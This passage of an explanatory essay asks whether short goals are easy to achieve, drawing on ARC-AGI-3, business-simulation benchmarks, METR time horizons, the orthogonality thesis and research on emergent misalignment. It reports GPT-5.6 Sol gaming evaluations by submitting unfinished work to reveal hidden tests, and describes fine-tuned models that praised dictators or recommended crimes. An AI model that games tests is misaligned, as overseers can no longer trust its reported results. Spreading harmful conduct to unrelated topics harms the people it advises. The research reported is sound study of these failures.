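
Credit for this result is in dispute. Hours before OpenAI's announcement, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had posted about progress he and Alpöge had made on the problem, using an approach that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had started. Buckmaster also described his dealings with OpenAI. The dispute affects what the result shows about difficulty, because if OpenAI's system started with that approach, other people had already done part of the search. Otherwise, the system had to find an approach as well as carry it out.

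On 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge announced a proof in which the fluid reaches infinite speed with no outside force. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, describes the result as stronger than OpenAI's, and Terence Tao's November 2026 post *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...* covers the proof. This result is at least as hard to prove as the September one, because zero force is one example of a smooth force. Yet the goal is hardly any longer, since it only adds the words "with no outside force" and removes f from the equation.

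P versus NP takes even less space to state: does every problem in NP also belong to P? It was still open in late November 2026, according to a Yam News report on the seven Millennium Prize problems. In 1975 Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay proved that a broad class of standard arguments cannot settle it. Their theorem is a reason to expect difficulty, but nobody could have inferred it from the question alone. The problem's still being open also doesn't show that it is harder than the Riemann hypothesis, which was open too until it was proved.

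### Games that come without instructions

In ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small computer games, the agent has to work out the goal as part of the task (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026). It sees a grid of 64 × 64 cells in up to 16 colours. On each turn, it can press one of a few keys, undo its last action or select a cell, depending on the game. Nobody tells it what the controls do, what the objects are or what counts as winning.

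Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy and introduces the basic interaction, and the later levels combine what the player has learned so far. The games use no words, numbers or familiar symbols, so knowing that a key opens a door, for instance, gives no advantage. The developers keep their informal names for the games private because a name could give away the goal or the mechanics.

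To make sure luck isn't enough, the developers run a program that presses buttons at random for up to a million steps. The program must not beat any level after the first. This makes the games like the combination lock with no light, except that a player who pays attention can learn from what happens on the screen.

The foundation also uses program length to judge whether two games are different enough. If each game takes a 1,000-line program to solve, but a single program of 1,000 lines or fewer can solve both, the games probably have too much in common. The test compares the lengths of the solutions, not the lengths of the goals.

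People can solve every game in the benchmark, most of them within a few minutes. As of March 2026, the best AI systems scored below 1%. The score depends on how many actions an agent takes compared with people, so an agent that finishes a level but takes far more actions than people do earns little. Time spent thinking between actions doesn't count.

By September this had reversed. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results on the Semi-Private games, which are separate from the public ones. ARC Prize ran the model in two setups. In the standard setup, the model could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. In the second, it also kept its earlier reasoning between requests, and the software condensed long histories.

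| Reasoning effort | Notes only | Earlier reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The games and the model are the same in both columns, so the gap comes from what the model could remember. An agent that loses its earlier reasoning about a game has to redo it. With low effort, keeping that reasoning raised the score from 17.5% to 98.0%.

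ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and, for each level, took the median number of actions among those who completed it. GPT-6 Astra, run at maximum effort with its earlier reasoning kept, used fewer actions than this median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model has learned how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI could solve the games.

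The model can write this knowledge compactly in its notes. For one game, a three-step plan reads "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 are the colours of two mechanisms. Each game's winning condition may be equally short and still be hard to discover. For example, "bring every block to the square of its own colour" would fit on one line, but a player who has never seen the game must first discover that the blocks move, that the colours matter and that matching them ends the level.

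ARC-AGI-3 doesn't separately measure the effort of finding the goal, because the player has to learn the rules at the same time. Legg and Hutter's objection to testing machines by reward applies here too. An experimenter could isolate this effort by telling half the players the winning condition and comparing how many actions each group needs.

### Making as much money as possible

Two benchmarks give an agent a one-line goal to pursue over months of simulated time. Both put a language model in charge of a business, as the earlier Vending-Bench did with a single vending machine. *MerchantBench* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026) gives agents an online shop and the goal "Maximize total assets". *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives them 20 vending machines and tells them to maximise net assets at the end of the run.

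| | MerchantBench (July 2026) | AutoVend (October 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated time | 365 days | 180 days |
| Products available | 98,843, with up to 50 on sale | 1,372 |
| Starting money, in yuan | 3,000, including a 1,000 deposit | 40,000 |
| Average final assets: three human novices | 218,000 | – |
| Final assets: fixed rules | 24,000 | 211,000 |
| Average final assets: best agent | 59,000 (Qwen3.7-Max) | 309,000 (GPT-6.1 Sol) |
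| Average final assets: weakest agent | 7,000 (DeepSeek-V4-Pro) | 92,000 (Kimi K3) |

These goals are unbounded, so no agent can finish them, and success can only be judged against a baseline. Measured against their starting money, all five models in AutoVend succeeded in every run, but four of them earned less than a program following fixed rules. The result also depends on which rules the program follows. MerchantBench's program does simple daily checks and restocks from a market report, and 10 of the 16 combinations of model and agent software beat it. AutoVend's program is much harder to beat because it uses standard inventory theory to weigh lost sales against the cost of unsold stock.

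The goal in MerchantBench is three words long, but the rest of the instructions run to several pages. They explain fines, refunds, shop ratings, delivery times and the conditions under which the shop closes permanently. The agent still doesn't know how much demand each product will have or which suppliers will be unreliable. It gets a turn every 12 simulated hours, so a full run has 730 turns.

An agent could check its assets at any time, so feedback was not the main thing it lacked. But it learned of refunds and bad reviews only after the orders had gone out, and had to trace them back to products it had chosen earlier. Some agents did this and replaced the products responsible, while others left them on sale.

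Many agents also did less as the year went on. In one run, Kimi K2.6 concluded on day 104 that the shop couldn't recover, and then did nothing on 355 of the remaining 523 turns. Qwen3.7-Max, which had the best average, decided in one run that the year would end on day 285, and stopped filling empty shelf space when 83 days actually remained. Claude Opus 4.8 wrongly inferred that removing weak products would send more customers to the others, and cut its range from 47 products to three.

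An agent can understand the goal and still make all of these mistakes. "Maximize total assets" stays the same all year, but the agent has to keep making new decisions as its cash, the seasons and its suppliers change. The human players had never run an online shop, but they kept adjusting their decisions throughout the year. They started with cheap products because they had little cash, moved to more expensive ones as they earned more, and went back to cheaper ones when the expensive ones sold badly. They also handled 9,442 orders on average, compared with 1,929 for the best agent.

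Only three humans played, so their average of 218,000 yuan is a rough guide, but it is far above the best agent's 59,000. A more serious limit is that MerchantBench tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, and stronger models have since come out. AutoVend tested newer models but has no human results, so it can't show whether those models have closed the gap.

In AutoVend, the weaker agents often wasted effort on details. One run by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash paid 35 yuan to visit a machine and add four items, though the machine had made only 5 yuan of gross profit since the previous day's visit. GLM-5.3-Flash tried to send 16 units of a product to four machines when the warehouse held only three units. It corrected the mistake, then repeated it five days later. Even GPT-6.1 Sol, the clear winner, set prices further from the best available than any other model. It made up for this with a better choice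 of products and fuller shelves, so a high total doesn't mean an agent is good at every part of the job.

### From cases to a correlation

Settling the Riemann hypothesis is a short goal that is hard to reach, which is enough to refute the claim that short goals are easy. It is harder to find out whether length and difficulty are correlated. None of the studies above could measure this, because MerchantBench and AutoVend each have a single goal and ARC-AGI-3 gives players no information about its goals.

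The famous cases are also a biased sample. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose its prize problems because mathematicians had tried and failed to solve them, and a problem that takes a page of definitions to state is less likely to become famous. Easy goals, such as switching on a lamp or copying out a million digits, are unlikely to become prize problems or benchmarks. A list of famous goals will therefore contain many short, hard ones, even if most short goals are easy.

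Comparisons between goals also need to use the same agent. In 2026, AI went from failing to prove the Riemann hypothesis to proving it, and from below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 to 99.9%, while the descriptions of these goals stayed the same length. A study that mixed results from March and September would measure the models' progress along with the difficulty of the goals.

Even in a careful study, the relationship between the length of a goal's description and its difficulty would depend on which goals were included. Longer descriptions would probably mean more work if each goal described a different object to build. But a planning goal can include a long list of facts that are already true, and if many of the goals did, the longest would often be among the easiest.

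Woolley and Stanley's attempt to breed six Picbreeder images again comes closer to a measurement. Each goal was to match a given picture, so its description was almost entirely the picture itself, and the search method was the same each time. The number of connections in a picture's original network and its number of failed runs have a rank correlation of about 0.8, where 1 would mean that both put the pictures in the same order. But there were only six pictures, and three tied because all their runs failed, so a few more pictures could change that figure considerably.

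## What predicts difficulty better than the length of the goal?

In the Picbreeder experiment, the small network that described each picture was also what the search had to find, so the correlation may mean that pictures are hard to breed when their *solutions* are long. Other possible predictors of difficulty are how many facts a planner has to track at once, how long a human expert would take, and how easily someone can check the result.

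### The simplest policy that does well enough

Hernández-Orallo (2013), in *Complexity distribution of agent policies*, measures the difficulty of an environment μ by the description length of its simplest best policy:

ħ(μ) = min { K(π) : no policy earns more than π in μ }.

If the lamp is straight ahead of the robot, "go forward and press" is enough, so the difficulty is low. In a cluttered room, even the simplest route to the same goal takes more instructions.

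Legg and Hutter had already pointed out that a very complicated environment can be easy. If the reward is always at its maximum, an agent that does nothing is as good as any other. They say it is natural to call a problem difficult when its simplest good solution is complex. But *universal intelligence*, their measure of how capable an agent is, doesn't weight environments by difficulty:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ).

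The sum covers every computable environment μ in which the total reward cannot exceed 1, and V is the total reward that agent π can expect there. K(μ) is the description length of the environment, including its goal, so each extra bit halves the environment's weight. An environment that takes one page of code to describe therefore counts for far more than one that takes a thousand pages, even if the short one rewards only finding an input that hashes to all zeros, which is practically impossible, and the long one rewards everything the agent does.

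Legg and Hutter chose this weighting to favour agents that use Occam's razor. Such an agent prefers simple hypotheses about the whole environment, not only the parts that affect its reward. The weight 2^(−K) therefore represents how likely an agent should consider each environment to be, and it does not measure difficulty.

Hernández-Orallo tested the policy-based measure in cellular automata, which are rows of cells that each hold a 0 or a 1 and all change together by a fixed rule. The tests used a ring of 21 cells. A cell's next value depended on its own value and those of its two neighbours, which allows 256 rules. An agent sat on one cell, saw only the cells around it, and could move one cell at a time and change the value of the cell it was on. It received a reward of ¼ for each 1 next to it, ⅛ for each 1 two cells away, and so on. The goal was the same in every environment, and specifying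 the rule takes only 8 bits.

Hernández-Orallo generated 1,900 random policies, each a program of up to 20 instructions, estimated their description lengths with a compression program, and ran each policy for 300 steps under four of the rules. A second experiment used 9,500 policies.

The length of the simplest best policy was an unreliable measure of difficulty. Under rule 110, the best of the 1,900 policies scored 0.74 and had a complexity of 7. The larger sample contained a policy that scored 0.81 with a complexity of 15, so the estimated difficulty more than doubled although the environment had not changed.

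A sturdier measure is the number of policies someone would have to try. Suppose they draw policies at random, giving each a weight of 2^(−K(π)) so that simple ones come up more often. How many must they draw for an even chance of finding one that gets at least 90% of the way from the average score to the best? Hernández-Orallo reports the binary logarithm of this number. Converted back, the estimates are roughly as follows:

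| Rule | Policies to try (sample of 1,900) | Policies to try (sample of 9,500) |
|---|---|---|
| 184 | 16 | 18 |
| 122 | 241 | 355 |
| 164 | 324 | 680 |
| 110 | 214 | 1,031 |

In the larger sample, finding a good policy took more than 50 times as many tries under rule 110 as under rule 184. The goal's length can't explain this difference, because it was the same for every rule. The environment's apparent complexity doesn't reliably predict difficulty either. Without an agent, rule 164 produces the simplest patterns of the four, yet good policies for it are harder to find than for rules 184 and 122. These results cover only four rules. Rule 110 also went from second easiest to hardest when the sample grew, so even the number of tries needed depends on which policies are tried.

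Hernández-Orallo (2015), in *Universal Psychometrics Tasks*, adds the policy's running time and a pass mark. The difficulty of a task μ becomes

min { L(π) + log₂ S(π, μ) : π scores at least 1 − ε },

where L is the policy's length in bits, S is the number of steps it computes and ε is the tolerance. Like Levin's measure, this corresponds to the work in a search through programs. There are about 2^L programs to try for about S steps each, and log₂(2^L × S) = L + log₂ S.

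The goal "choose the panel with fewer dots" has no definite difficulty until someone sets the pass mark. It comes from research on animals, including a dolphin called Talon, in which the subject sees two panels with up to 16 dots of various sizes on each. A program can do this task quite well without counting, by picking random points on both panels and choosing the panel where fewer of them land on a dot. It is right 57.5% of the time with one point per panel, 75% with ten, 85% with 50 and 87% with 100. Fifty points are enough for a pass mark of 80%, but a perfect score requires something more like counting.

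Difficulty also depends on what the agent observes during the task. An agent with only one attempt at reproducing a long fixed text needs a policy that contains the text. If the agent has several attempts and sees the correct text after each one, the short policy "copy what appeared last time" works from the second attempt onwards.

### How many facts at once

In 2012 Nir Lipovetzky and Hector Geffner proposed a measure of a planning problem's structure called *width*. A problem's width is the smallest number w for which a chain of sets of facts, each containing at most w facts, leads from the start to the goal. One more action must be enough to turn any shortest plan for one set into a shortest plan for the next, and any shortest plan for the last set must also be a shortest plan for the goal.

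Their search method explores outwards from the start and discards any state that contains no new combination of k facts. It begins with k = 1 and increases k by one each time the search fails. When k reaches the width, the search is certain to find a shortest plan.

The problem of the person locked in at home has width 1. Getting the keys makes "has keys" true for the first time, unlocking the door makes "door unlocked" true, and leaving makes "outside" true. Every state on the way contains a new fact, so a search with k = 1 keeps them all.

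The binary counter is different. Even with three bits and the goal "the top bit is 1", it has to go through 000, 001, 010 and 011 to reach 100.

| State | New single fact? | New pair of facts? |
|---|---|---|
| 001 | Yes: the lowest bit is 1 | Yes |
| 010 | Yes: the middle bit is 1 | Yes |
| 011 | No | Yes: the lowest and middle bits are both 1 |
| 100 | Yes: the top bit is 1 | Yes |

With k = 1, the search discards 011 and never reaches the goal, but it succeeds with k = 2, so the 3-bit counter has width 2. An n-bit counter has width n − 1, because just before the goal all n − 1 lower bits are 1, and every smaller combination of those facts has already appeared. The 50-bit counter therefore has width 49.

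A small width guarantees an easy search. With 50 true-or-false facts, there are about 10^15 states, but the search keeps at most 51 of them when k = 1 and 3,676 when k = 2. Width also stays the same under both ways of changing a goal's length without changing its difficulty: replacing a list of conditions with an inspector's signature, and padding the goal with facts that are already true and that no action can change.

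Lipovetzky and Geffner tried the method on nearly 38,000 problems from 37 standard planning domains, each with a single fact as its goal. It solved 37% of them with k = 1 and another 51% with k = 2, so most one-fact goals in these benchmarks are easy, unlike the counter.

But a large width doesn't always mean a problem is hard. Putting one given block on another has a width of at most 2, no matter how many blocks there are. The width of building a whole tower grows with the tower's height, but the tower is still easy to build from the bottom up. Lipovetzky and Geffner's planner handles such goals by achieving their facts one at a time, which works well when later steps don't have to undo earlier ones.

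### Expert time

For many tasks nobody can write down the facts and actions, but someone can time a person doing the work. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, rates tasks in this way. A model's *50% time horizon* is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. To estimate it, METR gives the model tasks that experts have already timed and fits a curve to the results:

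log( p / (1 − p) ) = α − β log₂ t.

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and α and β are chosen to fit the data. At p = ½ the left side is zero, so the horizon is t = 2^(α/β). A two-hour horizon refers to the time a person would take, and models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

The time a task takes people predicts AI agents' success well overall. According to METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), models at the time almost always succeeded at tasks that took people less than four minutes, but succeeded less than 10% of the time at tasks that took more than about four hours. The logarithm of human time accounted for about 83% of the variation in tasks' average success rates.

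The time a task takes people is a much weaker guide to the difficulty of any particular task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose time horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

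Difficulty for AI also rises unevenly with the time a task takes humans. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated this relationship from METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models. Difficulty hardly rose between two and 30 minutes but rose steadily outside that range. Extending a model's time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller advance than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

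Most of these tasks are too short to measure the newest models reliably. The Decoder notes that only five of the 228 take a person 16 hours or more, and that METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, puts Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) is METR's latest update and includes much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

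These figures depend on which people METR timed. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) calculates that if the recorded times were all too long or too short by the typical difference between people, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time would barely change.

Time horizon estimates also depend on what counts as success. GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes exploited the tests, for instance by submitting unfinished work to reveal hidden tests. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* gives its horizon as 11.3 hours if such runs count as failures. Counting them as successes makes the estimate too high for METR to consider reliable.

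METR also found that agents did worse on "messier" tasks, such as those where the environment changes by itself, a mistake is permanent, or the agent can't check its work. Agents also did substantially worse when people judged the whole result than when an automatic test graded the work. Two tasks that take an expert the same time can therefore differ a lot in difficulty for an AI agent.

METR counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, rather than a single thousand-hour task, because many people or copies of a model could divide them up. The same reasoning applies to copying out a million digits, which would take a person days, but no part of the job depends on understanding another.

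### Ease of checking

Training and search both work by trying things and keeping what succeeds, so the time needed to check each attempt matters a great deal. If a model needs feedback on 10,000 attempts, a program that checks each one in a second will finish in less than three hours, while an expert who needs an hour for each will take about five working years.

Some goals take a lot of work to check, even when the checking is automatic. The program that compares dots gets a different score on each set of panels, so a few trials can't show how good it is. By a standard statistical bound, it takes about 740 trials to be 95% sure of its success rate to within five percentage points. In the 2015 paper, Hernández-Orallo therefore adds the work of repeating the trials to the work of the search.

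Recent AI progress fits this pattern. Epoch AI, a research group, found that progress had accelerated on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily verify an answer. It warns that progress on other tasks may not have accelerated. AI companies have also deliberately targeted programming and mathematics, so easy verification may not be the only cause of the acceleration.

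METR's November update included tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. "Design a useful evaluation" is a short goal, but no short program can test whether an evaluation is useful, so an expert has to read each attempt.

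Short goals are often easy to check because they can have short tests, but a short test can take a long time to run. "Find a route through these 100 cities shorter than 5,000 kilometres" is easy to check by adding up the distances. "Find the shortest route through these 100 cities" is a slightly shorter goal, but adding up the distances doesn't show that no other route is shorter, and nobody knows a way to check that quickly in every case. For "Maximize total assets", anyone can read the balance in a moment, but they have to wait a year for the final figure. The million-digit string is a very long goal, but a computer can check it almost instantly.

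A goal can be easy to check but hard to achieve, such as finding an input whose hash is all zeros. Ease of checking predicts which kinds of goal AI systems will improve at quickly better than it predicts how hard a given goal is.

### What anyone can know in advance

The main weakness of measuring difficulty by the simplest adequate policy is that working out the measure requires solving the problem, which limits its use as a predictor. Any policy that works gives an upper limit on the length of the simplest one, but someone has to find a working policy first. Including running time and a pass mark makes the measure computable in principle, but the obvious way to compute it is to search through all the policies.

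Width has a similar problem, since its definition refers to shortest plans. But a planner can try k = 1 and k = 2 with little computation, and if both fail, the width is at least 3. People can also prove a limit on width for a whole family of problems, such as placing one block on another. Both methods require knowing the rules.

Nobody can time an expert on a task that no expert has finished, so for open problems there is little to use except estimates. For 29% of METR's 228 tasks, the human time is an expert's estimate instead of a measurement from successful attempts, and Cotra says such estimates are more common for the long tasks.

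The time it takes to check an answer is the easiest predictor to measure beforehand, because someone can often write the test and time it on a wrong answer. But it may not help much in predicting how many answers an agent will have to try.

In *Why Artificial Intelligence Needs a Task Theory*, Thórisson, Bieger and colleagues want a general theory that would estimate the time and energy a task requires, much as engineers use physics to work out what an aeroplane needs. They suggest calculating the ratio of successful action sequences to all possible ones. Counting every sequence is feasible only for very small tasks, so for a larger task they would multiply the ratios for its steps.

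For the two-button lock, this ratio is about one in a million, whether or not a light goes out after a wrong press. But an agent that remembers its failures needs about half a million attempts on average without the light, and at most 21 with it. Predicting difficulty therefore requires knowing both the number of solutions and what the agent will learn from its failures, which a designer can often find out before the first attempt.

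## Is a long goal harder to give to an agent than a short one?

Knowing how much work a goal takes doesn't tell designers how to get an agent to pursue it. The all-zeros hash goal is easy to express to a learning program, but the program will almost certainly never achieve it. A capable robot could do every chore involved in keeping a house the way its owner likes it, but its designers would struggle to write down what the owner likes, or to train the robot to pursue that and nothing else.

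### Intelligence and goals

The *orthogonality thesis*, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom named in 2012, is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake, and intelligence here means skill at achieving goals. It follows, according to *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), that training a very capable AI system doesn't guarantee that it will value human welfare or any other particular thing.

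Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* distinguishes a weak form of the thesis from a strong one. In the weak form, for any tractable goal (one where it is feasible to work out how to achieve it), there could be an agent that pursues it. In the strong form, that agent also need not be twisted, complicated or inefficient. Arbital summarizes this as "Goal-directed agents are as tractable as their goals."

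The main argument for the strong form is a thought experiment about payment. Suppose aliens offered people a million dollars for every paperclip they made. People would then ask how many paperclips a given policy would produce, and how to find a policy that produces a lot of them. These are factual questions with the same answers whether someone wants the paperclips or the money. People would also remember to eat and would look for better manufacturing methods, since both lead to more paperclips. An agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake could reason in the same way, so it would need no extra ingenuity.

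Some goals can't be achieved however much someone is paid to try. Arbital's example is making the SHA-512 hash of a description of the whole universe equal zero as often as possible. Nobody could work out how to do this for money, so an agent that wanted this outcome couldn't either. The same is true of making the number of apples on a table both even and odd.

A third kind of exception is a goal about the agent's own reasoning, such as making paperclips for some reason other than valuing them. Stuart Armstrong's *General purpose intelligence* gives the simpler example of an agent that wants to be an idiot, which might start out intelligent but wouldn't stay that way for long.

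### Objections to the thesis

Some people hold that a truly intelligent agent would realise that paperclips are pointless, or that nobody can understand what is right without wanting to do it. Arbital replies that an agent able to build vast structures around stars is just as powerful whether or not people call it "truly intelligent". Armstrong adds that if superintelligent systems tended to converge on one morality, designers with other aims would try to prevent this, and the tendency would have to survive all their attempts.

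A sufficiently intelligent agent interested only in paperclips will study physics if physics helps to make paperclips, so its narrow goal need not make it fall behind more curious rivals.

According to Arbital, the sheer number of possible minds supports only a very weak version of the thesis. If that number guarantees a brilliant mind that wants paperclips, it also guarantees a brilliant mind that believes 2 + 2 = 5. The argument from payment is stronger because it can't be adapted to defend false arithmetic. A mind that adds wrongly will miscount its paperclips, but wanting paperclips doesn't make a mind worse at counting.

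*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects that perception, learning and reasoning evolved to keep organisms alive, so what an organism learns depends on what it needs. It concludes that evolved intelligence is inseparable from values. That may be true of animals, but the weak thesis requires only that some design exists for each goal, and that design needn't have evolved.

*orthogonality is expensive* takes the orthogonality thesis to mean that engineers can cleanly separate an agent's goals from its intelligence, and a reader makes the same reply. Arbital accepts that some designs suit only certain goals. For example, AIXI-tl, a theoretical agent, can pursue only goals about its own sensory input, such as a reward signal, and would be difficult to adapt to make diamonds in the outside world.

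These replies defend the thesis as a modest claim about which agents are possible. Designers also need to know which agents their methods are likely to produce.

### Where length comes in

The thesis requires a goal to be tractable, but it doesn't limit the length of the goal's description. Building an aircraft to a full specification is a goal with a long description, but it is tractable, so the thesis implies that an agent with this goal is feasible.

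Extreme length is an exception. Armstrong excludes goals that would take five planets' worth of material to write down, or that the agent would need five years to check. In the comments on Arbital's page, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano suggests that less extreme lengths might also matter slightly. If only a tiny fraction of an agent's storage and internal communication carries information about its goal, its smaller parts can't take a long goal into account. An agent could store a pointer instead, such as "whatever is written in that envelope", but even the pointer may be longer than the simplest goals.

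Christiano expects the disadvantage to be small. In a toy model of two projects racing each other, being 5% less productive lowers a project's chance of winning from 50% to about 48%. These numbers are guesses, and they apply to an agent that already has its goal. The same is true of the argument from payment, which starts with people who already know what a paperclip is and want the money.

### How much information training has to supply

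"Good is a smaller target than smart", the first essay in the LessWrong sequence *Against Muddling Through*, argues that length matters a great deal when designers try to instil a goal. On this view, competence is fundamentally simple because it means searching the possible actions for those that score highest on some measure. Human values take much longer to describe. Training an agent to pursue a particular complicated goal therefore takes more selection than training it to pursue a particular simple one, though it is easy to end up with *some* complicated goal if it doesn't matter which.

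Information theory gives a rough way to put a number on this. If a learner initially gives the intended goal g a probability P(g), then singling it out takes about

log₂(1 / P(g))

bits of information, or that many ideally chosen yes-or-no answers. A goal with a probability of 1 in 1,024 takes ten answers. If each extra bit of description halves a goal's probability, as in Legg and Hutter's weighting of environments, a 1,000-bit goal takes about 1,000 answers and a million-bit goal about a million.

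So a longer goal is harder to instil in such a learner, but the difficulty grows only in proportion to the goal's length, whereas in a blind search it doubles with every added bit.

A goal's length may not predict how much training it needs, for two reasons. First, the learner's initial probabilities may have little to do with length as people measure it. Second, real training examples are rarely ideal questions. If two goals lead to the same action in every example, the learner can't tell which one its designers meant, even after a million examples.

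### Pointing to a concept the model already has

A language model already contains most human concepts, so the relevant length is the goal's conditional description length, which is how much information is needed to specify the goal given everything in the model. A short phrase that identifies the right concept might therefore be enough.

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, measured something close to this. They define the complexity of a task T for a model with weights θ as the length of the shortest program that uses the model and reaches a score of at least δ:

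C(T_δ | θ) = min { |p| : score of p with θ ≥ δ }.

No algorithm can compute this minimum, so they looked for short programs that worked. These programs contained a compressed prompt, compressed training examples, or small changes to the weights. They used the model itself to compress text, so text it could already predict well took few bits. Standard software libraries didn't count towards the length.

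| Model and task | Score before | Score after | Length of program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo3-32B, school maths problems | At most 29.6% | 72.2% | 4,358 bits |
| Olmo3-32B, school maths problems | At most 29.6% | 78.4% | About 1.2 million bits |
| Olmo3-7B, English to French | 22.6 | 34.4 | 3,992 bits |

(The translation scores are on BLEU, a scale that measures overlap with human translations.)

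The first program is about 545 bytes, roughly the size of 90 words of plain text. It works only because of what the model learned beforehand. With a randomly initialised version of Olmo3-7B, Vergara-Browne and colleagues could reach at most 1.1% on the maths problems, compared with 67.6% after pretraining. Raising the score further can require a much longer program. The program that scored 78.4% was about 275 times as long as the one that scored 72.2%, although a shorter program may be able to reach the same score.

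This is good evidence that a few thousand bits can get a pretrained model to do something complicated. It is weaker evidence about goals, because a model can answer maths problems correctly without having correct answers as its goal in any other situation. The lengths also don't measure the work of finding each program.

Matthew Barnett makes a related argument about values in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*. He notes that GPT-4, released in 2023, seemed to follow instructions and respect moral constraints fairly well. He argues that if a model can already judge what people would approve of, designers don't have to write those judgements out. He accepts that knowing what people value is different from caring about it.

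That distinction limits how much a short pointer can achieve. Training on predictions corrects false beliefs about chemistry, because they lead to wrong answers. It doesn't correct a wrong goal in the same way, since an agent can predict human approval perfectly and use the predictions to pursue something else. Designers still have to connect the concept to what the agent pursues, and they can't tell from the number of bits needed to name the concept how reliably training will make that connection.

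### Learning one fault or a bad character

Some of the best evidence about what training favours comes from *emergent misalignment*, in which a model trained to behave badly on one subject starts behaving badly on others. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) recounts how Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025. They fine-tuned (further trained) a language model on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model then sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes when asked about unrelated subjects. This happened in 20% of answers to eight selected questions and 6% of answers to a broader set of 48. When they presented the same code as material for a security course, the effect largely disappeared.

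Suppose a model is trained only on bad medical advice. The rules "give bad advice" and "give bad advice about medicine and good advice about everything else" both fit every example, so which one the model learns depends on what it was already inclined to learn. A learner that prefers short rules should pick the general rule because it is shorter.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) report in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that earlier work found the general solution much easier to reach than the narrow one, by measures of efficiency and stability. They tried to reach the narrow solution by changing how the learning rate varied during training, using one model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, and one dataset of risky financial advice. None of the 29 schedules they tested clearly improved the model's behaviour on other subjects while fitting the training data at least as well.

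A study of five models by Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, found a similar pattern. After training each model on unsafe medical or sports advice, they measured how often it gave unsafe answers on that subject, p_in, and on another, p_out. The two rates roughly followed

Φ⁻¹(p_out) = α + β Φ⁻¹(p_in),

where Φ⁻¹ is a standard transformation that stretches out rates near 0% and 100%, and the slope β shows how strongly the behaviour spreads. Changing the learning rate, the length of training or the usual penalties on large weights mostly moved models along the same line. Less bad behaviour elsewhere generally meant that the model had learned less of the behaviour in the first place.

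But models could still learn the narrow solution. When Mukherjee and colleagues trained only the last three layers, some models learned the unsafe medical advice well while giving safe advice on other subjects. The slope from medical advice to do-it-yourself advice was 0.37, compared with 0.63 when they trained only the first three layers. Excessive flattery spread equally easily whichever layers they trained.

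Nadaf's experiments suggest that the general rule may be short for a language model because the model already represents recklessness, so it needs little information to become reckless in general. Nadaf had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct process identical text twice, once as the words of a reckless speaker and once as those of a cautious one, and recorded the differences in its internal activity. Much of this pattern of differences was the same across four unrelated subjects, before any harmful fine-tuning. Blocking the shared pattern during fine-tuning reduced the share of broadly misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking a random pattern of the same size had no effect. However, blocking the shared pattern also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour, and Nadaf tested only one model.

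### Is it really a preference for short goals?

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested how far bad behaviour spreads in fine-tuned models, using 822 questions that a model could answer harmfully. The further a question was from the training data in the original model's internal representation, the less harmful the fine-tuned model's answers tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Presenting the same content as code instead of advice also cut misalignment by about half. Neither "behave badly", which would imply bad behaviour everywhere, nor "behave badly about medicine" describes the gradual decline with distance.

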